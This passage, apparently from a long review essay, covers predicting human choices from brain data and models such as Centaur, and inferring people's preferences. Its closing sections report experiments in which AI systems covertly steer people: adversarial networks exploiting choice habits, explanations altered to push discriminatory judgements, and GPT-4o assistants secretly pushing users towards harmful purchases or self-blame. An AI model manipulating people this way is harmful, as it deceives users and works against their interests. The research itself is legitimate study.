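Guggisberg and Mottaz put the accuracy of such predictions at 55% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A forecaster who gave the predicted button a probability of 60% every time and was right 60% of the time would have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the buttons people actually pressed would be only 0.51.

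A higher-resolution scanner did not improve on this result. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment but imaged the frontopolar cortex at a resolution of 1 mm instead of 3 mm. For each of 11 participants, they trained the classifier on all but one block of about 11 button presses and tested it on the remaining block. It could predict the button about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, but its accuracy peaked at 57%, just before the decision. That figure comes from the best location in the area they searched, so it may be slightly too high. The informative patterns also differed from person to person, so a classifier trained on one participant might be useless for another.

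An accuracy of 60% is consistent with two explanations. The brain may have settled on a button seven seconds ahead, and the scanner may read that decision poorly. Or the person may only have been leaning towards one button and not yet have decided. Shepherd favours caution because someone's earlier choices could easily give them a slight bias. When people imitated coin flips, their last seven flips predicted the next one up to about 58% of the time, without any brain scan. Bode and colleagues tested for patterns in the order of the presses and found a significant one in only one of 110 blocks, but they acknowledge that the test is not very informative for such short sequences. A stricter test would give a model the earlier presses first and measure how much adding the scan improves its predictions.

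Accuracy for other arbitrary choices is similar or somewhat better. Shepherd describes a later experiment by Soon and colleagues in which people spontaneously decided whether to add or subtract numbers. Brain activity up to four seconds before the decision predicted the choice with 59.5% accuracy. Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in 12 people. According to Guggisberg and Mottaz, these recordings predicted a left or right movement with about 70% accuracy more than a second before reported awareness. Lavazza reports that 256 neurons were enough to detect an approaching decision to move with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before awareness. More direct recordings seem to help, but the most accurate predictions also came much closer to the decision.

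### How random fluctuations can look like an early decision

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered another explanation of the readiness potential. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to reach a threshold. The activity x changes in each short time step Δt by

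change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

I is a steady push towards moving, which reflects the participant's knowledge that she should move fairly soon. The leak, kx, removes more activity as x rises. The last term is a random kick, where ξ is a random number that averages zero and c scales it. Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298.

A run starts with x at zero. The push and the leak balance when x = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, so the activity climbs to around that level over the first few seconds. Without noise, it would stay below the threshold and the person would never move. The table shows the last half-second of an invented run, in steps of 0.1 seconds instead of the 0.001 seconds used in the real simulations.

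| Time step | Activity before | Push minus leak | Random kick | Activity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.000 | +0.038 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.258 | −0.002 | +0.016 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.272 | −0.003 | −0.025 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.244 | −0.001 | +0.047 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.290 | −0.004 | +0.016 | 0.302 |

The activity crosses the threshold of 0.298 in the fifth step, and the person moves. If the last random kick had been −0.050, the activity would have fallen to 0.236 and the person would have kept waiting. Schurger and colleagues therefore use the word "decision" only for the moment when the activity crosses the threshold. They place it about 150 milliseconds before the button press, close to when people report the urge to move.

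The early rise in the readiness potential comes from averaging activity backwards from the movement. Every run in the average ends at the threshold of 0.298, so activity just before the end must be close to that value. Several seconds earlier, it could be well above or below 0.22. The average therefore rises smoothly from about 0.22 to the threshold, as though the brain had been preparing the movement all along. Similar rises that fell back before reaching the threshold don't enter the average, because no movement followed them.

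Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited before moving. The same settings then reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people, accounting for 96% of its variation over time up to the last 150 milliseconds. In a second experiment, they interrupted people with a click at random moments and asked them to press the button at once. If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it is already close to the threshold. The voltage had drifted further in the direction of a readiness potential before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third, even though nobody could have been preparing for an unpredictable click. Schurger and colleagues point out that these results show what the readiness potential could be but don't prove it.

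The model would explain why Libet's signal starts so early without assuming an unconscious decision at that point. It would also explain why engineers have had trouble using the readiness potential to detect that someone is about to move, because the activity often approaches the threshold without crossing it. Schurger and colleagues argue that the gradual build-up in individual neurons could arise in the same way.

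The model does not explain how a brain scan could predict left or right seven seconds ahead, because it has a single threshold for when to move and no mechanism for choosing a button. Rolls describes a simulated network with two equally attractive options, in which random firing before the options appeared predicted the choice on more than 68% of trials. Random fluctuations can therefore also tip a choice between two options, but this prediction worked over about half a second. If we ignore the threshold, activity in the threshold model with a leak of 0.5 has a correlation of e^(−0.5), or 0.61, with its activity one second earlier, but only 0.03 with its activity seven seconds earlier.

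Slower fluctuations might last long enough. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, used a version of the model in which the noise itself is correlated over time, as it is in real brains. Whether this version could account for the predictions by Soon and colleagues is an open question.

The noise may also change before a movement. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a wait with people following an instruction to skip. Brain signals varied less from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but the drop was larger before the freely chosen ones. The accumulator could reproduce this only if its noise decreased as the action approached. This suggests that some consistent preparation takes place, and that the readiness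 potential is not just an effect of averaging.

### Decisions that matter to the person

Pressing a left or right button has no consequences, so people have no reason to prefer either. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the readiness potential also appears when people have a reason to prefer one option. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks, participants chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed.

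A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary presses but not the deliberate choices. This fits the accumulator model, because a preference for one charity reduces the influence of random fluctuations on the choice. The evidence that deliberate choices had no readiness potential at all is weaker. The first analysis was inconclusive, and a second, with a different baseline, favoured no signal by about three to one. Five of the 18 people showed a significant build-up before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

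In *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) recorded brain activity while 25 people solved a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. The readiness potential was more sustained before moves people had planned themselves than before moves they made on instruction, especially at the start of a sequence. These moves had a purpose, although the stakes were low, so the readiness potential is not confined to arbitrary button presses. But the finding concerns average signals and does not predict which move a person will make.

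Other recent experiments study awareness rather than try to predict a choice. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, interrupted people at unpredictable moments while they typed words, and found that conscious intention emerged more than a second before the action. That is much earlier than the 200 milliseconds in Libet's experiment, so his method may have missed the beginnings of awareness. Guggisberg and Mottaz had suggested that awareness builds up gradually and that early brain signals might belong to its first stages. However, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, concluded that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. Even if awareness begins a second or more before an action, that would not explain predictions made seven seconds before it.

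The donation experiment produced a much better forecast than any of these brain recordings. Participants rated the charities before the main task, and 91% of their deliberate choices agreed with those ratings. Agreement was 99% when the two ratings were far apart and 83% when they were close, but only 52% for arbitrary presses. The ratings therefore predicted decisions about $1,000 before people had seen the pair they would choose from. People were aware of the preferences they reported, so an accurate early forecast doesn't by itself mean that the decision was unconscious.

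## Does predicting a choice reveal the process behind it?

The charity ratings predicted most of the decisions about $1,000 but did not show how participants made them. One participant may have compared what the two charities do, and another may have picked the name she knew. Different processes can produce the same choice, so a forecaster can predict the choice correctly while misunderstanding how it was made.

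Binz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which different strategies often lead to the same choice. Participants had to choose the better of two invented products, each of which four experts had approved or rejected. When expert 1, the most reliable, approves only one of the two, that product is the better one 90% of the time. For experts 2, 3 and 4, the figures are 80%, 70% and 60%. A participant could count the approvals, weight each approval by the expert's reliability, or follow the most reliable expert who approves only one product, a strategy known as take-the-best. If experts 1, 2 and 4 approve product A and only expert 2 approves product B, all three strategies lead to A.

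Counting and weighting never favour opposite products in this task, because even the two least reliable experts together (0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3) outweigh the best one (0.9). They differ only when both products have the same number of approvals. Take-the-best can disagree with both. If experts 1 and 4 approve A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 approve B, take-the-best chooses A and the other two strategies choose B. A model tested mainly on pairs where the strategies agree could predict people's choices well without using their strategy.

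### The case against Centaur as a theory

Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a step in the wrong direction. They think a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms, such as a memory whose contents fade, and that Centaur provides none. They call it a model of behaviour without cognition.

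Orr and colleagues mainly argue that Centaur's success with human data would be weak evidence about the human mind, because the network could have done just as well with data from a very different kind of mind. They contrast it with Soar and ACT-R, two older attempts at a general theory, which are computer programs with explicit rules and memories. Neither program allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. A network like Centaur could reproduce both patterns if they appeared in its training data. A failure would also be hard to learn from, since the fault could lie in the data, the training method or any of 70 billion parameters.

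They also point out that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. This ratio overstates the problem, because nearly all of those parameters came from Llama and stayed fixed. Fine-tuning added only about ten per choice. Centaur also predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data, which it could not have done by memorising. But the argument about flexibility still holds, because a network can generalise well from any behaviour that follows regular patterns.

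*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* describes a mistake called the ascription fallacy, in which people see a machine produce the same output as a human and explain both with the theory that explains the human. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but they stay in the air by different means. The LAPITHS framework scores how many of the mechanisms in a psychological theory a system actually contains. For the two-step task, which separates habit from planning, it uses three requirements from the standard theory:

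- The system updates its estimates of value after each reward.
- It works out the value of a first choice from where that choice is likely to lead.
- It holds information in a memory of limited capacity.

Centaur gets credit only for holding information, which is half of the memory requirement. If the three requirements count equally, its structural score S is 1/6. The framework's ratio, (1 − S)/(S + 0.01), is then 0.833/0.177, or about 4.7. A ratio below 1 would indicate that the system works largely as the theory proposes.

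The value of this score depends on the theory behind it. Centaur fails the first requirement because its parameters stay fixed during a session, but its predictions do change as the transcript grows, and one could reasonably count that as learning. If people don't do the task the way the standard theory proposes, a low score may not count against Centaur.

LAPITHS also reports an experiment in which five other language models received information about the task's reward structure but no training on Psych-101. Some of them predicted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur does. The comparison is rough because the researchers could not obtain every model's probabilities directly, so they estimated them by asking for each decision 150 times and counting the answers. They also did this at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make a model give the same answer every time, so their probabilities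 came from variation that the setting should have removed.

A third criticism comes from a thought experiment in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), which imagines a demon that can describe any task perfectly, including the procedure used to carry it out. A person does different things when choosing between slot machines and when memorising letters, but in both cases Centaur takes in a text and predicts how it continues. If the demon compared all 12,720 possible pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments, it would therefore judge that Centaur was doing the same task in every one. On this view, Centaur processes written accounts of what participants did rather than taking part in the experiments itself.

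The conclusion depends heavily on how the demon describes a procedure. If it described everything a brain does as neurons passing signals to each other, all human tasks would be the same too. But the comparison with a reader helps explain Centaur's recall of 256 digits and its reaction time of 1 millisecond, since a story can contain either.

### Evidence from code and brain scans

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies of how people understand computer code. In many of the tasks, participants had to work out what a short program would print. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's. It should have had little advantage on tasks so different from psychology experiments if it had learned only the habits of people in those experiments. Centaur also relied less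 than Llama on a participant's earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task.

This result counts against the view that Centaur only continues patterns in earlier choices. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that it has learned general regularities of human thinking. But fine-tuning may only have taught it how much people's answers usually vary, which would improve its predictions on almost any task.

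Brain activity provides evidence beyond the choices. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with cover stories that Centaur had not seen in training. They recorded the numbers inside Centaur before each choice and after each result, then predicted each brain region's activity from a weighted sum of those numbers. They fitted the weights separately for each person and region on two blocks of scans and tested the predictions on a third. Centaur was not trained on brain data, but its numbers predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer tested, and much better than the values inside a conventional learning model. In scans of five people reading sentences, the correlation between predicted and actual activity rose by only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013).

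Suppose a brain region becomes more active after a win, and one of Centaur's numbers rises after a win. A weighted sum can use that number to predict the region's activity, even if the brain learns by changing connections between neurons and Centaur only has the result in its input. For this reason, Orr and colleagues argue that the scans mostly show that both systems are responding to the same task. This could also explain why the conventional learning model did badly. It keeps track of only a few values, so the weighted sum has far fewer numbers to combine, no matter how closely the model's learning rule resembles a human's.

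### Using Centaur to improve a readable theory

A model can help researchers find a better explanation without explaining the mind itself. Binz and colleagues showed this with the experiment about expert ratings. They asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations was that people count the approvals and follow the best expert only if there is a tie.

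The team turned this rule into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

L is the probability the model assigned to all the observed choices together, and k is the number of parameters fitted to the data, so the score penalises complexity. Lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7, which was better than the three older strategies but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. Some of the participants' behaviour was therefore predictable in a way the rule did not capture.

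To find out what it missed, the researchers compared the two models choice by choice and looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the largest advantage. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals but with the support of a more reliable expert. An example is choosing A when experts 1 and 4 approve it, although experts 2, 3 and 4 approve B. The rule could not predict this because it considers the best expert only after a tie. The team replaced it with a weighted average of the two strategies:

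V = σ × V_best + (1 − σ) × V_count.

V_count is the number of approvals. V_best weights the approvals by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least, so each expert outweighs all the less reliable ones combined. In the example, A has a V_best of 1.125 and a V_count of 2, while B has 0.875 and 3. The average is higher for A if σ is above 0.8. This model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, with two parameters for each person.

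Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths introduced this method, scientific regret minimization, in 2020. Training the predictive model normally requires a large dataset from the same task. Centaur had already learned from many tasks, so Binz's team could use the method on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

The team concluded that people combine two rules of thumb and do not weight the experts' ratings. The formula can't establish this, because an average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With σ = 0.9, it gives the same values as weighting the four experts by 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, so someone who mixes the two rules would make the same choices as someone who strongly favours the best expert in this way. The result is therefore evidence against the weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the original weighting strategy, but not against weighting in general.

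The evidence also comes from very few people. The researchers used only the one in ten participants they had kept out of Centaur's training, and they scored the improved model on the same choices that had suggested the improvement. That model should be tested on new participants.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, automated the procedure. They started with each of the three older strategies, written as a short computer program, and revised it over five rounds. In each round, they fitted the program to every participant and picked out the choices where its error exceeded Centaur's by at least 0.05. For example, if Centaur gave a choice a probability of 0.80, the program had to give it about 0.76 or lower. They then gave those choices and the program to Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, and asked it for a better version.

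After five rounds, the programs had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. Many of them gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. This makes the earlier result less dependent on one team's interpretation of ten choices, although the participants were again people from the same experiment. The method is also limited to finding patterns that Centaur has already learned to predict.

### Networks small enough to read

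Researchers can also start with a neural network so small that they can see how it works. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. A recurrent network carries information from one choice to the next, and each unit holds one number. The tiny networks often predicted choices better than the usual psychological models, and about as well as much larger networks.

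A network with one unit has to summarise everything it has seen in a single number, such as how strongly a player currently prefers the left-hand slot machine. Researchers can plot how that number changes after a win or a loss. In a simple learning model, the change follows a fixed rule:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).

With α = 0.3, a win (a reward of 1) raises a value of 0.5 to 0.65 and a value of 0.9 to 0.93. The value always moves 30% of the way towards the latest result, so the plot is a straight line. A network can learn a curve instead. If a player with a strong preference hardly reacts to a loss but an undecided player reacts a lot, the curve will show it. Ji-An and colleagues found departures of this kind. For example, learning rates varied, and players' tendency to repeat a choice depended on their current preference.

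We can learn something about the process from such a network that we can't learn from Centaur, because anyone can read the network's rule and look for a case where it fails. If one or two numbers are enough to predict someone's choices as well as a large network does, the behaviour probably has a simple structure. But the person's brain may produce that behaviour in another way, just as someone who mixes two rules of thumb can look like someone who weights the experts.

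### Cake by preference or by mistake

All these methods try to find the steps that lead to a choice. It is harder still to find out whether the choice was what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner p turns those values into behaviour. All the person's biases and mistakes belong to the planner. Her behaviour, or policy, is

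π = p(R).

Suppose someone always chooses cake over fruit. She may prefer cake, or she may prefer fruit but keep giving in to temptation. More extreme explanations fit her behaviour too.

| Planner | Value of cake | Value of fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest value | +1 | −1 | Cake |
| Perverse: takes the option with the lowest value | −1 | +1 | Cake |
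| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

The perverse explanation works for any behaviour. For every planner p, there is an opposite planner −p that treats good as bad and bad as good, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we also reverse the reward function, the two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Watching her in more situations doesn't help. If the first explanation correctly predicts what she eats at home, at parties and on holiday, so does the second. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and the problem remains, so even a perfect version of Centaur would not solve it.

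Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A programmer can turn one explanation into its opposite by adding a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long, and we can't use simplicity to decide whether someone loves cake or hates it.

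Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices may even favour the wrong kind of explanation. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. One possible explanation is that whatever she does has a value of 1, and she takes the option with the highest value. This adds almost no length to the description, but it implies that she wanted every mistake she made. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number affects her bid for a box of chocolates.

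The result about opposite explanations has a mathematical proof, which assumes that the programming language can express simple operations briefly. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support only with examples.

Someone who always chooses cake might love it, or might secretly hate it and always pick the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject the second explanation because of assumptions we already have about people, not because of anything we observed. A forecaster will predict cake under either explanation, but the difference matters to someone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that if a helper knows nothing about the true reward function, then whatever the helper does, some reward function would make the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

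### What distinguishes a preference from a mistake

Researchers often assume that people usually choose what they value most but make random errors, as in the softmax rule. This assumption rules out the perverse planner. It also implies that someone who repeatedly chooses cake must like it, which is wrong if she keeps making the same mistake.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman allowed for repeated mistakes in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They wrote models of people with particular biases and false beliefs, then used Bayes' rule to work out which combination of preferences, beliefs and biases best explained a person's choices. One bias was hyperbolic discounting, in which people give much less weight to consequences that are even slightly delayed. A consequence with value u and a delay of d days counts as

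u / (1 + kd),

where k is the strength of the bias.

Suppose eating fruit is worth 3 to someone, and eating cake is worth 6 but has a bad effect the next day. She may mind that effect a lot (5) or a little (1). If she minds it a lot, cake is worth 6 − 5 = 1 overall, and she would be better off with fruit. If she minds it a little, cake is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and is the better choice. With k = 1, the discounted values are as follows.

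| When she chooses | Cake, large cost | Cake, small cost | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the counter | 6 − 5/2 = 3.5 | 6 − 1/2 = 5.5 | 3 |
| A day ahead | 6/2 − 5/3 = 1.33 | 6/2 − 1/3 = 2.67 | 3/2 = 1.5 |

She prefers cake at the counter whether the cost is large or small, so an observer learns little about the cost by watching her there. When she orders a day ahead, she prefers fruit if the cost is large and cake if it is small. Suppose the observer initially considers a large and a small cost equally likely and uses the softmax rule with η = 2. Seeing her choose cake at the counter lowers the probability of a large cost from 50% to 42%. If the observer also saw her order fruit the day before, the probability rises to 83%.

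Evans and colleagues used routes through a town in a similar way. Someone who sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way may have given in to temptation. Someone who takes a longer route that avoids the shop may know that she would give in. When the researchers asked people to explain such choices, their explanations, like the model's, included biases and false beliefs as well as preferences.

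This approach needs the right data, such as choices made in advance, and a list of possible biases. It also needs an assumption about which part of the model represents a mistake. The calculation treats the undiscounted values as what the person really wants and the discounting as a bias. Someone else could argue that she simply cares more about today than tomorrow, so her behaviour at the counter reflects her true preferences. Both interpretations use the same formula and make the same predictions, so choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

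Researchers could also study her planner in tasks where they know the reward, such as games that pay money for points, and then assume she uses the same planner in a café. That assumption may be wrong, because someone who is careful with points may still be impulsive about cake.

If she regularly says she wishes she had eaten fruit, most people would take that as strong evidence of what she wants, which assumes that her regret reflects her preferences better than her choices do. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such judgements are unstable. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Brain recordings could help rule out planners that don't resemble anything in the brain, but researchers would still have to decide which activity represents what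 she wants.

### Can a language model supply the reasons?

The shoppers who compared identical stockings showed that people's stated reasons can be wrong, but such reasons may still contain useful information. A language model can easily write plausible reasons for a simulated person. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested whether these can replace the reasons real people give.

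In one study, 94 women in India saw descriptions of three sunscreens, rated how likely they were to buy each one on a scale from 1 to 5, and then explained why. Language models sorted the written answers into seven kinds of reason, such as price and trust in the evidence. Each reason counted as +1 if it supported buying, −1 if it was an objection and 0 if it did not come up. A statistical model given only information about the respondent and the product predicted the ratings with an average error of 0.863 points. Adding people's reasons reduced the error to 0.625.

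For 30 difficult cases, the researchers also asked a language model to predict the reasons from the same information about the respondent and the product, without showing it her rating or her own explanation. They then gave the statistical model different sets of reasons.

| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error on the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The respondent's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
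| Those of a randomly chosen response | 1.853 |
| Simulated by the language model | 2.276 |

Simulated reasons were worse than no reasons at all. The language model often repeated the selling points in the product description, even for people who had rejected them. For example, one respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulated respondent might give the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. Respondents had given only 21% of the reasons the language model predicted.

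The comparison gives people's own reasons an advantage. Respondents explained themselves after choosing a rating, so someone who had just given a product 2 out of 5 would naturally write an objection. Their reasons may predict the rating partly because they justify it rather than because they caused it. The study is also small and covers a single product. It is good evidence that these simulated reasons could not replace real ones, but it does not show that the real ones were accurate.

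### Simulating the circuits themselves

Another way to study the process is to simulate the neurons that carry it out. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of a fruit fly's brain based on a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron has a leak and a threshold, like the accumulator model of spontaneous movement. When the researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding. Simulations of human abilities are less closely tied to real brains. Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012, used 2.5 million simulated neurons to perform eight tasks, and it recalled the first and last items in a list best, as people do. However, its designers chose the connections to carry out functions they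 had specified, rather than copying them from a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped all its connections, so researchers cannot yet use a simulation to trace a particular person's irrational choice to the circuits that produced it.

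## Can a model of someone's biases be used to steer their choices?

Steering a choice, like predicting it, doesn't require understanding the process behind it. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether an AI system could use records of some people's behaviour to learn how to steer other people's choices.

The researchers first trained a small recurrent network to predict people's next choices in a simple game. They then used this network as a stand-in for human players to train a second network, the adversary, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. The adversary controlled part of the game and earned points whenever the stand-in did what the researchers wanted. Finally, new participants played against the adversary.

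### Three games against an adversary

In the first game, people chose between two squares, and each choice produced a smiling face (a reward) or a sad one. The adversary assigned the rewards to make people choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It set which squares would give a reward before each choice, but over 100 rounds it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The stand-in had been trained on data from 484 people in an earlier study. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, although the other square had just as many rewards.

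The adversary assigned the target's rewards to rounds when the player was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards to rounds when she was unlikely to choose that square. Suppose she chooses the target on 70 rounds and the other square on 30. If the rewards fell at random, about a quarter of her choices of each square would be rewarded. If she instead finds 20 of the target's rewards and only three of the other square's, 29% of her target choices are rewarded, compared with 10% of her other choices, so her own experience gives her good reason to prefer the target.

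This kind of steering therefore doesn't require the player to make an obvious mistake. In simulations, another adversary got a simple learning formula to choose the target 73% of the time. But each adversary relied on the habits of the learner it had trained against. The one trained for people got the formula to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained for the formula got the human stand-in to choose it only 58% of the time.

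In the second game, people had to press the space bar for a common symbol but not for a rare one, which appeared on 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbol and had no information about the individual player. The stand-in had learned from 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. People made more mistakes on the rare symbol as the game went on, so the adversary showed it more often towards the end. It still spread these appearances out, since a cluster would probably have kept people alert.

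The 139 people who played against this adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This effect is small, and its size is uncertain because the researchers tested the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people randomly, and excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

The third game tested trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee could return any share of it. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The stand-in had been trained on data from 232 people whose trustee repaid random amounts, so it could learn how a repayment affects the next investment. Ordinary trustees may repay generous investors more, which could have made it hard to separate the effect of repayments on investments from the effect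 of investments on repayments.

One adversary was designed to earn as much as possible from 209 investors. It repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary was designed to equalise both players' total earnings. If the investor sent 10 units, for example, this adversary tended to return about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with 20. Across 155 investors, it produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or random repayment.

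Participants played for very little money, receiving 40 cents plus one cent for each smiling face in the first game or each unit earned in the third.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest the adversaries exploit general versions of the biases psychologists have described, but they leave the connection to particular biases to later research. The method also depends on the stand-in staying accurate in situations the adversary creates, which may be unlike anything in the training data. In the first game, the adversary steered the stand-in to the target 76% of the time, but real people only 70% of the time. The researchers suggest the new participants may have differed from those in the training data.

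### Changing the explanation but not the advice

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin tried to steer people by altering the explanations that accompany an AI system's advice. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. In each case they saw an AI recommendation and an explanation of how much each detail, such as age or occupation, contributed to it.

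The researchers trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, and it predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. They then used it to find explanations that would push people towards discriminatory decisions. In the income task, for example, they tried to make participants judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it. Control groups saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME.

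Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates. For example, if participants wrongly predict reoffending for 40% of the black defendants who do not reoffend, but for only 25% of the white ones, the gap in false positives is 15 percentage points. Altered explanations significantly increased this gap in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives (missed cases) in the text-bias task. The other five of the eight comparisons were not significant, though one in the toxicity task was borderline.

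Participants received $1.20, plus a $1 bonus if they were more than 85% accurate. Their answers had no consequences for the people they judged.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, and Li and Yin conclude that people usually fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings are fairly weak evidence of this, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and someone can find an explanation useful while suspecting that it swayed them. The effect also may not involve a bias, since a false explanation can mislead even a careful reasoner.

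### An assistant with a hidden aim

An AI system can adapt its approach to a person during a conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. One tried to help the user, another secretly aimed to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

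Each participant considered either three purchases or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. They rated four options before and after talking to the assistant. One option was meant to be best for the participant. The harmful options included a low-priced product with a costly subscription and, for emotional problems, blaming oneself.

| Decision and assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Participants who mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
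|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Purchases, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Purchases, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional problems, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different rates of harmful switches for purchases (35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one with a hidden aim), but the gap is large either way. Adding psychological tactics did not produce more harmful switches. Nobody asked participants directly whether they thought the assistant had a hidden motive, so more of them may have been suspicious.

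We can't tell from this trial whether knowing a person's weaknesses makes manipulation more effective, because all three assistants had the participant's personality scores. The stakes were also hypothetical. Participants imagined themselves as a fictional user and spent no money, so they had less reason to resist bad advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with real stakes in finance, health and public policy. These experiments measure separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's decisions.

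### Does persuasion depend on irrationality?

AI systems can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in text. They could be doing this by supplying more information, so their success doesn't show that they exploit irrationality.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI systems with human persuaders in conversations about UK policies. AI systems raised people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash bonuses. Coaching with the AI system that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

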